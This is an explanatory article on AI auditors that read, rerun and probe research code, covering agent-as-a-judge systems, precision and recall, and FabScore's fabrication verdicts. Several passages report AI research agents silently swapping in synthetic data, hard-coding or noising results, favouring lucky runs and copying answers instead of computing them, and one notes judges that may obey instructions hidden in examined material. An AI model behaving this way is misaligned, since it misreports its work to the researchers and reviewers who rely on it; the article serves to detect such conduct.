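# AI auditors that run, change and test research code

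## What can an auditor that runs code do that a reader cannot?

An AI auditor of research is a language model that checks a study for errors and fabrications. A reading auditor only reads the paper, and sometimes the code and records, and judges the study from that text. Other auditors are agents, which repeatedly choose an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and see what it returns. An agent that is allowed to run a study's code is an executing auditor. It can repeat the experiments and also change them to test whether the result holds.

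Suppose a team trains a program to tell two species of moth apart in photographs, and its paper reports an accuracy of 91% on 1,000 test photographs. The code looks sound to a reader. It loads the training pictures from one folder and the test pictures from another, trains the program, and counts the correct answers. But an auditor that runs a ten-line script to compare the two folders picture by picture finds that 400 of the test pictures are also in the training folder under other file names. The program classified all 400 correctly. Of the 600 new pictures, it got 510 right, which is 85%. Machine learning researchers call this data leakage. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes it as an overlap between training and evaluation that inflates the score.

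In a study like this, the paper describes what the researchers did, the code is the programs they ran, and the data are what the programs worked on, here the photographs. Logs are records that the programs write while they run, such as the settings, the error after each round of training and the final score. Result files hold the raw output, such as the program's answer for each test picture. Everything but the paper is usually kept in one folder, called the workspace. A claim is one checkable statement in the paper, such as "91%".

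A flaw can be in any of these parts, so *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides a science auditor's work into checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. The moth team's mistake is in the data, so nobody could find it by reading the paper or the code.

### Five levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on what it may open and what it may run.

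An auditor that has only the paper can check whether its argument is consistent. The reviewer instructions for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) describe this work fairly well. Reviewers verify proofs and check whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results. A good reader catches many problems this way. But the paper is the authors' own account, and a well-written account can be consistent even if the experiment went differently or never took place. The moth paper, for example, passes these checks.

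An auditor that has the code can check whether the programs do what the paper describes. Much of this work is clerical. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), the auditor verifies that every function named in a report exists in the source and that every parameter has the stated value. These checks matter because paper and code often disagree. In *Position*, a paper on how conferences might check experiments, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out that some details appear only in the code, while processing tricks that raised a score can be missing from the published code. Code can also contain a methodological mistake, such as training on the test data, that no reader of the paper would suspect. In the moth study, the code correctly keeps training and test pictures in separate folders.

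Code alone does not show that anyone ran it, so the auditor needs the logs and result files to check whether the experiment happened and whether it produced the number in the paper. The auditor in *ReproBridge* (2026), a system for making machine learning studies easier to reproduce, compares executed code, logs and extracted values to look for copied measurements, altered outputs and substituted computations. Logs also preserve runs left out of the paper. If a team tried twenty variants and published only the one that did best on the test set, the logs would show all twenty. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which Agent Laboratory, a program that carries out research projects by itself, replaced the data it had been given with a synthetic dataset. The log listed faster training or prototyping as the reason, but the finished paper did not mention the swap.

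Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences collect logs, but concede that logs do not rule out data leakage and that AI has made them easy to forge. The moth team's log is genuine and records 910 correct answers out of 1,000.

An auditor that can rerun code does not have to trust the log, because it can check for itself whether the code gives the reported result. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), an agent checks the submitted code against the paper, runs it where feasible, compares the outputs with the reported results, and lists the results that remain unverified. Running the code also shows which part of it produced the results. A workspace may contain four slightly different evaluation scripts, and a reader has to guess which one produced the table. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that conferences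 monitor programs as they run to confirm which path through the code generates the reported numbers.

The moth study passes this test as well. The code runs, the duplicates are still in the folder, and the screen shows 91%.

An auditor can expose the problem only if it is allowed to change the code and run new experiments. It can then test whether the result would hold if the duplicates were gone, the pictures came from another country, or the training started from another random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an auditor that can do this for research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Part of its job is to try a study's findings on a new model or new data.

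Some tasks are better done with less access. An agent that knows the expected answer can copy it instead of computing it, or stop looking once it gets close. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) therefore proposes a research format that keeps the exact results in a separate layer, so that a checking agent can receive the code and the method description without them. Bai and colleagues also withhold the report from the agent that repeats the experiments, and have another agent compare the outcomes afterwards.

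An outside auditor often cannot choose its level. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 systems that automate research. Of these, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Rerun, reimplementation and probe

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely, and the words cover quite different pieces of work.

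A rerun means running the authors' code again. It tests reproducibility, which the Association for Computing Machinery defines as an independent team obtaining the reported results with the original code and data. Hicsonmez and colleagues adopt this definition. If the numbers match, the reported results came from that code, including any mistakes it contains. If they don't match, the cause may be harmless. Training usually involves chance, so two honest runs can differ slightly, and a newer version of a library can change a score or stop the program from running.

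In a reimplementation, the auditor rewrites the experiment from its published description and runs the new version. Edward Raff, whose work the same paper describes, tried this with 255 papers and did not consult the official code even where it existed. A matching result is stronger evidence here than in a rerun, because a bug in the original code can't carry over into the new version. A different result is harder to interpret, since the original result may be wrong, the paper may have left out a detail, or the person or agent who rewrote the experiment may have made a mistake. A reimplementation also protects only against errors in the parts it replaces. Someone who rewrote the moth program from scratch but trained and tested it on the same two folders would probably also get close to 91%.

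A probe is a run the authors did not do, which tests whether the result holds when something is changed. Scoring the moth program on the 600 new pictures is one example.

Chen discusses two benchmarks that test different skills in AI agents. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce published results using existing code, in 270 tasks drawn from 90 papers. In PaperBench, they try to replicate 20 machine learning papers by building the experiments themselves. An agent might be good at one and poor at the other, so conclusions about auditors should take into account which skill a benchmark measures.

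### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it carries out some of what it writes. The model writes a command, and the software runs it in the workspace and adds the output to the text that the model sees. This repeats until the model submits its report or reaches its limit on time or money. Ding and colleagues name ReAct, which interleaves reasoning with actions, as part of the toolkit that today's research agents build on.

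In the moth study, an agent might begin by listing the files and opening the training script. It runs the evaluation and gets a score of 91%. It then writes a script that computes a fingerprint for every picture, a short string of characters that is the same for identical files, and finds 400 matches. Next it scores the program again on the other 600 pictures, a step it could not have planned before seeing the matches. A model that grades a fixed text in one pass (LLM-as-a-judge) cannot run this kind of follow-up test, whereas an agent-as-a-judge gathers its own evidence before giving a verdict.

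The loop also lets an agent recover from errors. Bai and colleagues describe research agents that find two arrays with mismatched dimensions, print the dimensions, and correct the code. An auditor needs this ability because research code often fails on a new machine. But an auditor that repairs the code as it goes may end up testing something the authors never wrote. Early versions of MechEvalAgent risked modifying the source files, so its developers restricted which files it could touch and used version control to watch for changes.

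The output of a run should count for more than a model's opinion of the code, because it shows what the code did. A model that reads a program and declares it correct is predicting what the program would do from how similar programs usually behave. That prediction is likely to be right when the code is ordinary, and likely to fail when the code only looks ordinary or when the problem is in a file the code loads. But the script would have printed 400 matches whatever the model predicted, and anyone with the two folders can run it and get 400 again.

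Ding and colleagues argue more generally that self-criticism, search and memory help an agent explore but do not guarantee that anything independent has checked a claim. For the same reason, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* gets its answer key for reported results by re-running the code, so that the key does not depend on any model's opinion of which results are right.

An auditor that runs code still relies on the model's judgment to choose what to run and to interpret the output. An agent that doesn't compare the folders, for example, will get 91% and report that the study checks out.

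### Precision and recall

Comparing auditors requires at least two measures, because an auditor can miss real flaws or report flaws that do not exist.

Suppose a batch of papers contains 10 real flaws. An auditor reports 8 flaws, of which 6 are real and 2 are false alarms. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reported, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A second auditor, which flags flaws more readily, reports 40 in the same papers and catches all 10 real ones. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 25%. Which auditor is better depends on who has to deal with the reports. Thirty false alarms are a nuisance for an author who knows the code well and can dismiss each in a minute, but they may be far worse for a conference that would have to investigate every one.

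Measuring either figure requires knowing which flaws are real. Recall requires a complete list of them, which nobody has for an ordinary paper, so researchers often plant flaws and count how many the auditor finds. Precision is also hard to measure, because some apparent false alarms may be real problems. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a sample of an auditor's complaints about code that counted as correct included real divergences between the code and its description, as well as contradictions in the benchmark's own instructions.

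Running code could plausibly improve either figure. A run can show that a suspected flaw is not real before the auditor reports it, and it can reveal a flaw that nobody suspected. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps in practice.

### Why the question arose

For most of the history of computing, a study took people months, and other people could more or less keep up with the reading. Keeping up is now harder because AI scientist systems can carry a study from idea to experiments to written paper with little or no human work. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI gave the first version of its system a starting template of code, and the system came up with ideas, ran experiments to test them and wrote a full paper. Each paper cost as little as $15, according to *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026).

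*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the imbalance between producing papers and reviewing them. It describes a system of the same name that had 160 graphics processors and wrote 166 complete papers in its first public deployment. Volunteers then spent about three weeks reviewing the papers and finished 140. The system left its proposals, code, logs and results in a shared workspace, so an auditor could have examined those too.

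Conferences and archives are under the same strain. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Most reviewers of such papers are unpaid. The preprint server arXiv has capped how much one person may submit, amid a surge of low-quality work produced with AI (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*).

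Human reviewers rarely run code even when they have it, and the rules do not require them to. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, tells reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track that they need not read the supplementary material, which often includes the code. It advises those who do run code to treat it as untrusted and isolate it. ICML, in its *LLM Policy*, expects reviewers to read the body of the paper but not necessarily the supplement. Time is also an obstacle, since rebuilding someone else's software environment can take longer than reading the paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Commenting on a problem an AI reviewer had found, one scientist said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out".

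Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at the submissions they had handled as area chairs, who oversee reviewers, at recent computer vision conferences. In this small, informal sample, 16 of 74 submissions came with some code. Two of the 48 reviews of those 16 submissions mentioned the code, both to say that the reviewer appreciated the effort.

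## What is an agent-as-a-judge, and does it run the code it judges?

An LLM-as-a-judge grades a fixed text in one pass. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the work under evaluation, C is whatever else the judge receives, such as a marking scheme or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what it learned in training.

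Judging in a single pass is usually enough for a chatbot's answer or a summary, but it suits the work of agents badly. An agent that has spent hours on a project leaves behind code, result files and a trajectory, which is the record of every action it took and the response it got. The trajectory can be far too long to read in one go. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnoses the failures of AI systems on 100 research tasks, deals with transcripts of more than 4 million characters. The judge also has many things to check. In an earlier version of their survey, from January 2026, You and colleagues argue that a judge applying many criteria in a single pass tends to give coarse scores, and that models favour long answers and answers that resemble their own.

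The bigger problem is that the text may not include the fact needed to judge the work, such as whether a file the agent reported saving is actually on the disk.

### The 2024 judge

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed having one agent judge another's work, and gave the approach its name. To test it, they built DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks. One task is to write a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech. Its requirements include loading the recordings, cleaning the audio, building a particular kind of neural network and saving its accuracy to a named file. The benchmark has 365 requirements in total, and many depend on earlier ones. For example, the saved accuracy means little if the program never loaded the recordings.

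Three developer agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a 30-minute limit. Three experts, who also co-wrote the paper, then graded the agents' output. They first spent 58 hours grading separately, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then spent another 28.5 person-hours debating until they reached a consensus, which became the standard for the automated judges. By that standard, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each met about 29% of the requirements when prerequisites were taken into account, and each fully completed one task.

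The automated judge had eight modules. Zhuge and colleagues added them one at a time, dropped any that clearly worsened its performance, and measured how often its verdicts on OpenHands matched the experts' consensus.

| Module added | What it does | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides from the collected evidence whether a requirement is met | 65.0% |
| Graph | Maps the project's files and how they depend on each other | 76.0% |
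| Read | Opens files in 33 formats, including code, images and video | 82.2% |
| Locate | Finds the files that a requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Search | Looks up relevant snippets of code | 86.1% |
| Retrieve | Picks out relevant parts of the trajectory | 90.2% |
| Planning | Decides what to do next | 88.5% |
| Memory | Keeps earlier verdicts for later use | 88.0% |

The best version of the judge kept only the ask, graph, read, locate and retrieve components. Memory probably hurt because one wrong verdict could influence the next. Search helped little in projects of a few hundred lines because a model could read all the code.

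The judge chooses what to read, but none of its eight modules runs code. Retrieve comes closest, because it searches the trajectory for error messages and other output from when the developer agent ran something. That evidence is second-hand, and sometimes there is none. Zhuge and colleagues remark that OpenHands often didn't run the code it had just written.

Choosing well made a large difference. With access to the workspace but not the trajectories, the agent judge agreed with the consensus on 89% of requirements for MetaGPT, 84% for GPT-Pilot and 90% for OpenHands, compared with 84%, 65% and 60% for the LLM judge. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts on about 57% of OpenHands' requirements, nearly as many as the LLM judge, because the experts accepted only about 43% when they ignored prerequisites. Individual experts agreed with the consensus on 85% to 89%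 of requirements on average, about as often as the agent judge.

The agent judge cost $30.58 for the full evaluation and took just under two hours. The LLM judge cost almost the same, $29.63, but finished in 11 minutes. Zhuge and colleagues estimated the human grading at 86.5 hours and about $1,300, assuming $15 an hour, a very low wage for an expert.

The experts did not all run the code either, which limits what their agreement with the judge proves. One wrote afterwards that there was "No need to run the code", and another judged the code by eye without running it. Only the third described checking whether code executed. The experts' discussions may have corrected some of the resulting errors. Still, a judge that reads code can agree closely with people who mostly read it while both miss a bug that only a run would expose. The experiment is good evidence that an agent finds the right files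 better than a single pass does, but it provides almost no evidence about flaws that can be found only by running the code.

Later accounts have made it less clear whether the 2024 judge runs code. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, writes that it could check whether code compiled at intermediate stages. The November 2026 version of the survey by You and colleagues classifies it under code execution, but a table in the January version correctly lists its tools as graph, locate, read, search and retrieve. Yu also reports that the judge differed from the human majority only 0.3% of the time. That figure is the difference between two overall acceptance rates, since the judge accepted 42.6% of OpenHands' requirements and the experts accepted 42.9%. On individual requirements, they disagreed nearly 10% of the time.

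Judges that run things are slightly older than the name "agent-as-a-judge". In September 2024, a month before Zhuge and colleagues' paper, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described its evaluator agents in *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024). The evaluators had a command line, a browser and a code editor. In one task, Devin had to build a dashboard showing live data from a server. The evaluator logged in, checked that a gauge showed a value within 10% of 170 kilowatts, and ran commands to find out whether the data-collection program was running. Cognition checked the evaluators' precision and recall against known answers but published no figures for either.

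### What the term means now

In January 2026, You and colleagues sorted agentic judges by how much freedom they have. *Procedural* judges follow a fixed workflow, *reactive* judges change course according to what they find, and *self-evolving* judges can rewrite their own marking criteria. The researchers described the shift to agentic judges partly as a move "from intuition to execution", which may have encouraged the idea that an agentic judge runs code by definition.

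Their November definition is more useful because it is based on what a judge checks and how it uses the result. At each step t, the judge takes an action a_t based on its state s_t, the information it has so far. It receives an observation o_t, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test, and updates its state to s_{t+1}. The verdict comes from the final state, ŷ = g(s_T), whereas an LLM judge would have only x and C. To qualify, a system must carry out at least one check for the sake of the evaluation, which can mean obtaining evidence, testing a specific claim, or reconsidering a judgment in light of another check. It must then use the result in the verdict or in a later step of the assessment.

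This definition excludes some systems that look agentic, such as ten copies of a model that score the same paper independently and then vote, even if each has a different persona. It also excludes a judge that plans checks but never carries them out. Two models that read a paper and revise their verdicts after seeing each other's criticism do qualify, even if they don't run anything. So does a procedure that always runs the code first and then gives the output to a judge.

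Calling a system an agent-as-a-judge therefore doesn't establish that it ran any code. The survey lists 34 judges that use tools and counts 17 of them as able to execute code, but one of those 17 is the 2024 judge, which could not.

An agentic judge doesn't necessarily give better verdicts than an ordinary one. You et al. compared the two kinds on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two fixed answers. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge, which can call a code interpreter, scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best non-agentic model. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, compared with 67.7% for the best non-agentic model. Several other agentic judges did much worse than either. The systems used different models with different training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools. A pair of finished answers also gives an agent much less to investigate than a workspace does.

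### Who runs the code?

Audits of research code differ in who runs the code, if anyone does. The judge may read without running anything, a separate process may run the code and pass the output to the judge, or the judge may decide for itself what to run.

A judge that **only reads** the code, without running it, needs the fewest resources and works even when the hardware the code requires is unavailable. This kind of judging has become more thorough since 2024. The judge in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) traces the values in each plotted figure back to the saved data and code and checks the method against the task description, which a reader could not do from the figure alone.

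In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores a software project and writes a checklist for a particular bug. A second model uses the checklist to choose among 16 attempted fixes without running them. When the agent wrote the checklist without seeing the project, the share of bugs fixed by the chosen attempt fell by 4.0 percentage points for one set of attempts and 1.4 for another. The effect is modest, but tests, rather than anyone's reading of the code, determined which fixes worked.

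Tests can also be wrong. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement between its reading-based scores and test results to tests that don't match what the task asked for. Even so, a judge that only reads has to assume that the saved data came from the saved code.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for that trust. The agent under evaluation writes code to replicate a paper, along with a script called reproduce.sh that runs all of it. When the agent finishes, the graders copy its work to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and run the script there. This lets them distinguish results the code produces from results the agent typed into a file beforehand. The UK government's version of the benchmark, in Inspect Evals, keeps this separation by scoring the work as a separate task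 in a fresh sandbox.

A language model then grades the work against a list of requirements written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 papers have 8,316 such requirements in total, and the judge marks each as met or not met. Some cover whether the code looks right, others whether a certain experiment ran, and the rest whether the results match the paper. The requirements form a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

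The judge sees different files for different requirements. When it decides whether a result matches, it sees the script, the log and the files that the run produced or changed, but not the rest of the source code. If a program just printed the paper's numbers, the judge could accept them at this step, and would have to catch the trick when it checks the requirements about the code. The judge also never sees the whole submission at once, because it ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

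Starace and colleagues tested the judge on human-graded attempts to replicate five papers. Using o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, the judge achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.83 and cost about $66 per paper. Random guessing scored 0.49. They consider the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human judge but less accurate than an expert.

A cheaper version of the benchmark skips the run and grades only the code, which costs about $10 per paper. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48, so the code-only score was a weak guide to how well the full replication went. Part of the difference may come from chance, since the agent made separate attempts for the two versions.

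A separate run ensures that every submission gets the same treatment and that no judge can forget to run the code, but it tests only one thing. In PaperBench, the agent under evaluation writes the script, so it decides what the graders will run. A judge that saw only such a run of the moth study could not check for duplicate pictures.

**Some judges decide for themselves whether to run code**, using their own command line. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives its judge the same kind of sandbox as the research agent it grades, with instructions to rerun calculations that need little compute whenever a claim looks suspicious and reading cannot settle it. Failures that often require this include wrong units, leaks between training and test data, and undisclosed use of synthetic data. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) goes further and gives the judge all the tools and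 computing resources that the replicating agent had, plus the original figure that the agent was trying to reproduce. The judge has to check whether the experiment tests the original paper's claim, since an agent could match the figure without doing that. MechEvalAgent also belongs to this group.

Besides relying on the model's judgment, this freedom makes scores harder to compare, because two runs of the same judge may investigate different things. To address this, Cognition averaged over several evaluator runs, and the AutoResearch judge must complete a fixed series of stages. You et al. also warn of a security risk, since a judge with access to tools may obey instructions hidden in the material it examines or cause damage by running something it shouldn't.

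The best way to audit research seems to be to run the code in a fixed way first and then let the judge investigate freely. The run shows whether the code produces the reported number, and the judge can then focus on whether that number is meaningful.

### Does the verdict depend on the evidence?

A judge can gather evidence and still reach a verdict that barely depends on it. Measuring accuracy alone won't always reveal this, because a judge with no basis for its verdict usually sounds as confident as one that has checked.

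Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, propose two conditions for a judge to be grounded. Its evidence must be independent of the answer under review, since otherwise the checker rereads the answer and agrees with it. The evidence must also differ between a good answer and a bad one, because even a reliable test can't help choose between two answers that both pass it.

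These conditions were tried on MARCH, a system that runs no code. For each of two solutions to a programming problem, one model forms an opinion, a second splits the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first model's reasoning. MARCH then picks the solution with more claims that pass the check. It picked the correct solution only 20.7% of the time, while the same underlying model was right 73.4% of the time when simply asked which solution was correct. MARCH mostly declared ties, which counted as wrong answers.

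The logs indicate that the judge's accuracy was low because it asked the same questions about both solutions in 76.6% of comparisons and its checker agreed with 80.7% of all the claims it checked. A user could take both measurements before trusting the judge, since neither requires knowing which solution is correct. When Aly and colleagues withheld a verdict wherever the questions were identical, accuracy on the remaining half of the comparisons rose to 36.9%, still far below the plain model's. The experiment used small models and short programs, so the numbers may not carry over to research audits, but both measurements would be easy to adapt.

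Running code makes the first condition easier to meet but does not guarantee the second. If a test never reaches the faulty part of the code, the faulty program will produce the same output as a sound one.

Where correct answers are available, a judge can be tested more directly by changing the evidence and seeing whether its verdict changes. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) does this for an agentic judge of financial spreadsheets. For each of 109 criteria, it pairs a spreadsheet that meets the criterion with one containing a deliberate error that is not easy to spot. Over three runs, the judge got 98.2% of its 654 verdicts right, wrongly faulting a clean spreadsheet once and missing an error 11 times. These results are excellent, but each flawed spreadsheet had one unambiguous error and the judge knew which criterion to check, whereas an auditor of research has to work out for itself what might be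 wrong.

Sometimes the evidence a judge needs does not exist yet. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI characters in a simulated family, including how they handle conflict, which might not arise in an ordinary session. The judge therefore joins the family as one of its members and creates the situations it needs to observe. For example, it asks another character for a favour and watches whether the character does it.

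This judge found enough evidence for a verdict in 92% of cases, compared with 56% for a judge that read the log in one pass and 54% for an agent that could search the log. Better searching did not help when the event had never happened. Agreement with human labels was 70% for the judge that took part, 33% for the one-pass judge and 40% for the searching agent. This comparison puts the two that only read at some disadvantage, because "insufficient evidence" counted as a disagreement even when it described the log accurately. But the judge that took part also recognised 60% of the failures that people had identified, compared with 8% for the one-pass judge and 32% for the searching agent. Family quarrels are very different from research code, but the judge was doing much the same thing as an auditor that runs a probe.

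## How does an auditor rerun a study and reach a verdict?

An auditor reruns a study one claim at a time. It finds the code behind each claim, runs it, and compares the output with what the paper reports. Running the commands is usually easier than deciding which code belongs to which claim, how close two numbers need to be, and what to conclude when the code won't run.

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that audits papers written by AI. A coding agent, which writes and runs programs, first lists a paper's claims. It settles the claims it can by reading, runs code to check the rest, and then gives each claim one of six verdicts. Chen and colleagues also published their full instructions to the agent, which cover many of the difficult cases.

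### Matching claims to code

Before running anything, the auditor needs an unchanged copy of the authors' workspace. Otherwise it may fix a bug, lose track of the fix, and report that the study works. The agent in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* works on a copy and numbers every attempt to run something, saving the command, the raw output and any code changes under that number. FabScore's agent is not allowed to edit the source files, and it writes new output to a separate folder so that nobody mistakes that output for the authors' results.

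The auditor then lists the claims. FabScore's agent collects every figure and every numerical result in the tables and the results section. It leaves out settings the researchers chose, such as the number of training rounds. A number that appears in both a table and the text counts once. This gave 6,978 claims from 144 papers, about 48 per paper. The conference audit treated a whole table or figure as one item and got 133 items from 36 papers, fewer than four per paper. Error counts from different audits are therefore hard to compare. If a faulty script fills a table with forty numbers, FabScore counts forty faults and the conference audit counts one.

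To find the code behind each claim, the conference had authors fill in a checklist with a row for every table and figure. Each row listed the script, the exact command, the expected output and running time, and how much a rerun's results might differ from the paper's. Authors also stated whether their code could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

Most auditors have to find the code themselves. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, an auditor that first writes a structured record of each claim, with its dataset, metric, settings and reported result. It then reads the README and configuration files to find out how the project runs, before turning to the code relevant to that claim.

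An auditor that only searches a project's files for a reported score can miss an error, because the matching number may come from a different experiment. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers from five AI scientist systems, including their own. One paper by AI Scientist-v2, a later version of Sakana AI's system, reported a score of 25.39, but the code submitted with it scored 22.79. The higher number came from an ablation, a side experiment in which the system removed part of a method to see what that part contributed. The ablation's result was saved in the same project, so a search-only auditor would have found 25.39 and passed the claim.

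### What reading can settle

FabScore's agent reads the paper and the workspace before it runs anything. This can show that the saved results support a claim, that the code or files contradict it, or that there is nothing to check it against. The agent runs code only for claims that are still unresolved, and only if the workspace contains something that could resolve them.

Some papers blatantly contradict their own code or results. One paper from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, reported a success rate of 85.5%, defining success as reaching the task's goal within a step limit. The evaluation script produced that rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any successes. A rerun would have printed a number near 85% and appeared to confirm the claim, so reading the code was a better test than running it. Another paper, by the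 automated research system FARS, reported a gain of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file recorded a gain of 2.2.

The agent's instructions also guard against hasty verdicts. To verify a figure, the agent needs the data behind the figure or has to generate it again, because a finished image in the workspace could be left over from an earlier experiment. A missing file doesn't prove fabrication, and if a script could recreate the file, the agent has to try that before reaching a verdict. If the code for a claim is missing, the claim counts as unverifiable.

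### Running the rest

To run the code, the auditor has to rebuild its environment: the libraries, software versions and data that the code expects. Agents have become very good at this. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, which gives an agent a study's code, data and README but no other instructions. They first corrected errors in the benchmark and dealt with 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from an existing file. The best agent solved all 39 of the resulting tasks, and the next four solved 38 each.

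These studies, though, came from a collection of code already known to run. Shen and colleagues had less success with 188 repositories, or published project folders, from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on the best published AI models without human help. They set aside 92 repositories, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, a problem an agent can do little about even if it is excellent at installing software.

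The auditor also needs a rule about which repairs it may make to get the code running. ReAgent may correct a file path or a software setting but may not change the algorithm or the experimental method.

Runs can also be slow. FabScore's agent looks for the smallest command that can settle a claim, and it reuses output from earlier runs if that output fits the claim exactly. One run can therefore settle a whole table. The conference audit allowed 30 minutes for each table or figure. Within that limit, the agent produced fresh numbers or plots for 48 of the 133 tables and figures, counting those from reduced versions of experiments. The commands took 6.34 hours in total.

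### How close is close enough?

Code that uses no randomness should reproduce a number exactly, apart from rounding. Much research code is like this. In the benchmark *CORE-Bench* (2024), only 17 of 181 questions had answers that could change from run to run. When code does use randomness, as training code usually does, the auditor has to decide whether the gap between the original result and the rerun is larger than chance would produce.

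Suppose a paper reports a mean accuracy of 84.1% over three random seeds, and a rerun with three new seeds gives a mean of 82.8%. In both sets, the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary, is 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(0.8²/3 + 0.8²/3) ≈ 0.65 points.

The gap of 1.3 points is therefore 2.0 standard errors. With hundreds of runs, a gap of 1.96 standard errors would be enough to pass the usual 5% test for a real difference. But three runs give only a rough idea of how much the results vary, so the test has to be stricter. Two sets of three runs give 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to 2.78, so the auditor can't rule out that the gap is due to chance.

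The auditor can't conclude that the paper is right, either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 3.1 points, so the paper's method could be three points worse than reported. More runs would help. With ten seeds per side and the same means and standard deviations, the gap would be 3.6 standard errors, well above the threshold of 2.10 for that many runs.

In practice, auditors use simpler rules, some of them generous. CORE-Bench ran each study three times by hand and accepted an answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next run's result. For three runs with a mean of 84.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that range is about 80.1 to 88.1, so a rerun at 80.5 would pass. Meng and colleagues ran each evaluation five times and accepted a gap of up to 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger. With a standard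 deviation of 0.8, that allows 2.4 points. They left one of their five tasks out of this check because its score depended partly on how fast the code ran, which varies between machines.

Small gaps between reported and rerun scores can also reveal a bias when an auditor looks at them together. Meng and colleagues found 13 papers in which the reported score and the rerun measured the same thing but gave different values. In nine of these, the gap was under 5%, small enough to come from a different random seed. But all nine reported a better score than the rerun. If chance alone decided the direction of each gap, that would happen about one time in 512. A more likely explanation is that the systems tended to report their luckier runs.

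### Choosing a verdict

FabScore's six verdicts separate claims that hold up, claims that conflict with the evidence, and claims the agent could not check. The table shows how often the agent gave each verdict.

| Verdict | When the agent gives it | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Saved files, the code or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
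| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The data and procedure match, but the reported number is wrong | 3.0% |
| No code files | The workspace contains nothing relevant to the claim | 28.8%, including the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | There is some relevant material, but not enough to decide | Included above |

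In FabScore, a claim counts as fabricated if the paper doesn't match the code, the data or the output, whether or not the mismatch was deliberate. Many of the 21.2% of claims that count as fabricated could therefore be accidents. In 24.0% of the experiment fabrications, for example, the code computed a formula or metric incorrectly. In another 44.6%, a fixed or simulated value replaced part of the experiment, which is harder to explain as an accident. "Mismatch" would still have been a better name for the category, because "fabrication" usually implies intent.

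A claim can have several faults. A paper might report 90% accuracy on real patient records when the code generated fake records, calculated accuracy with the wrong formula and saved a result of 70%. FabScore's agent labels each claim by its earliest fault, in the order data, experiment, result, so it would label this one data fabrication. This rule keeps the labels consistent, but the 3.0% for result fabrication therefore excludes wrong numbers in claims that also had an earlier fault.

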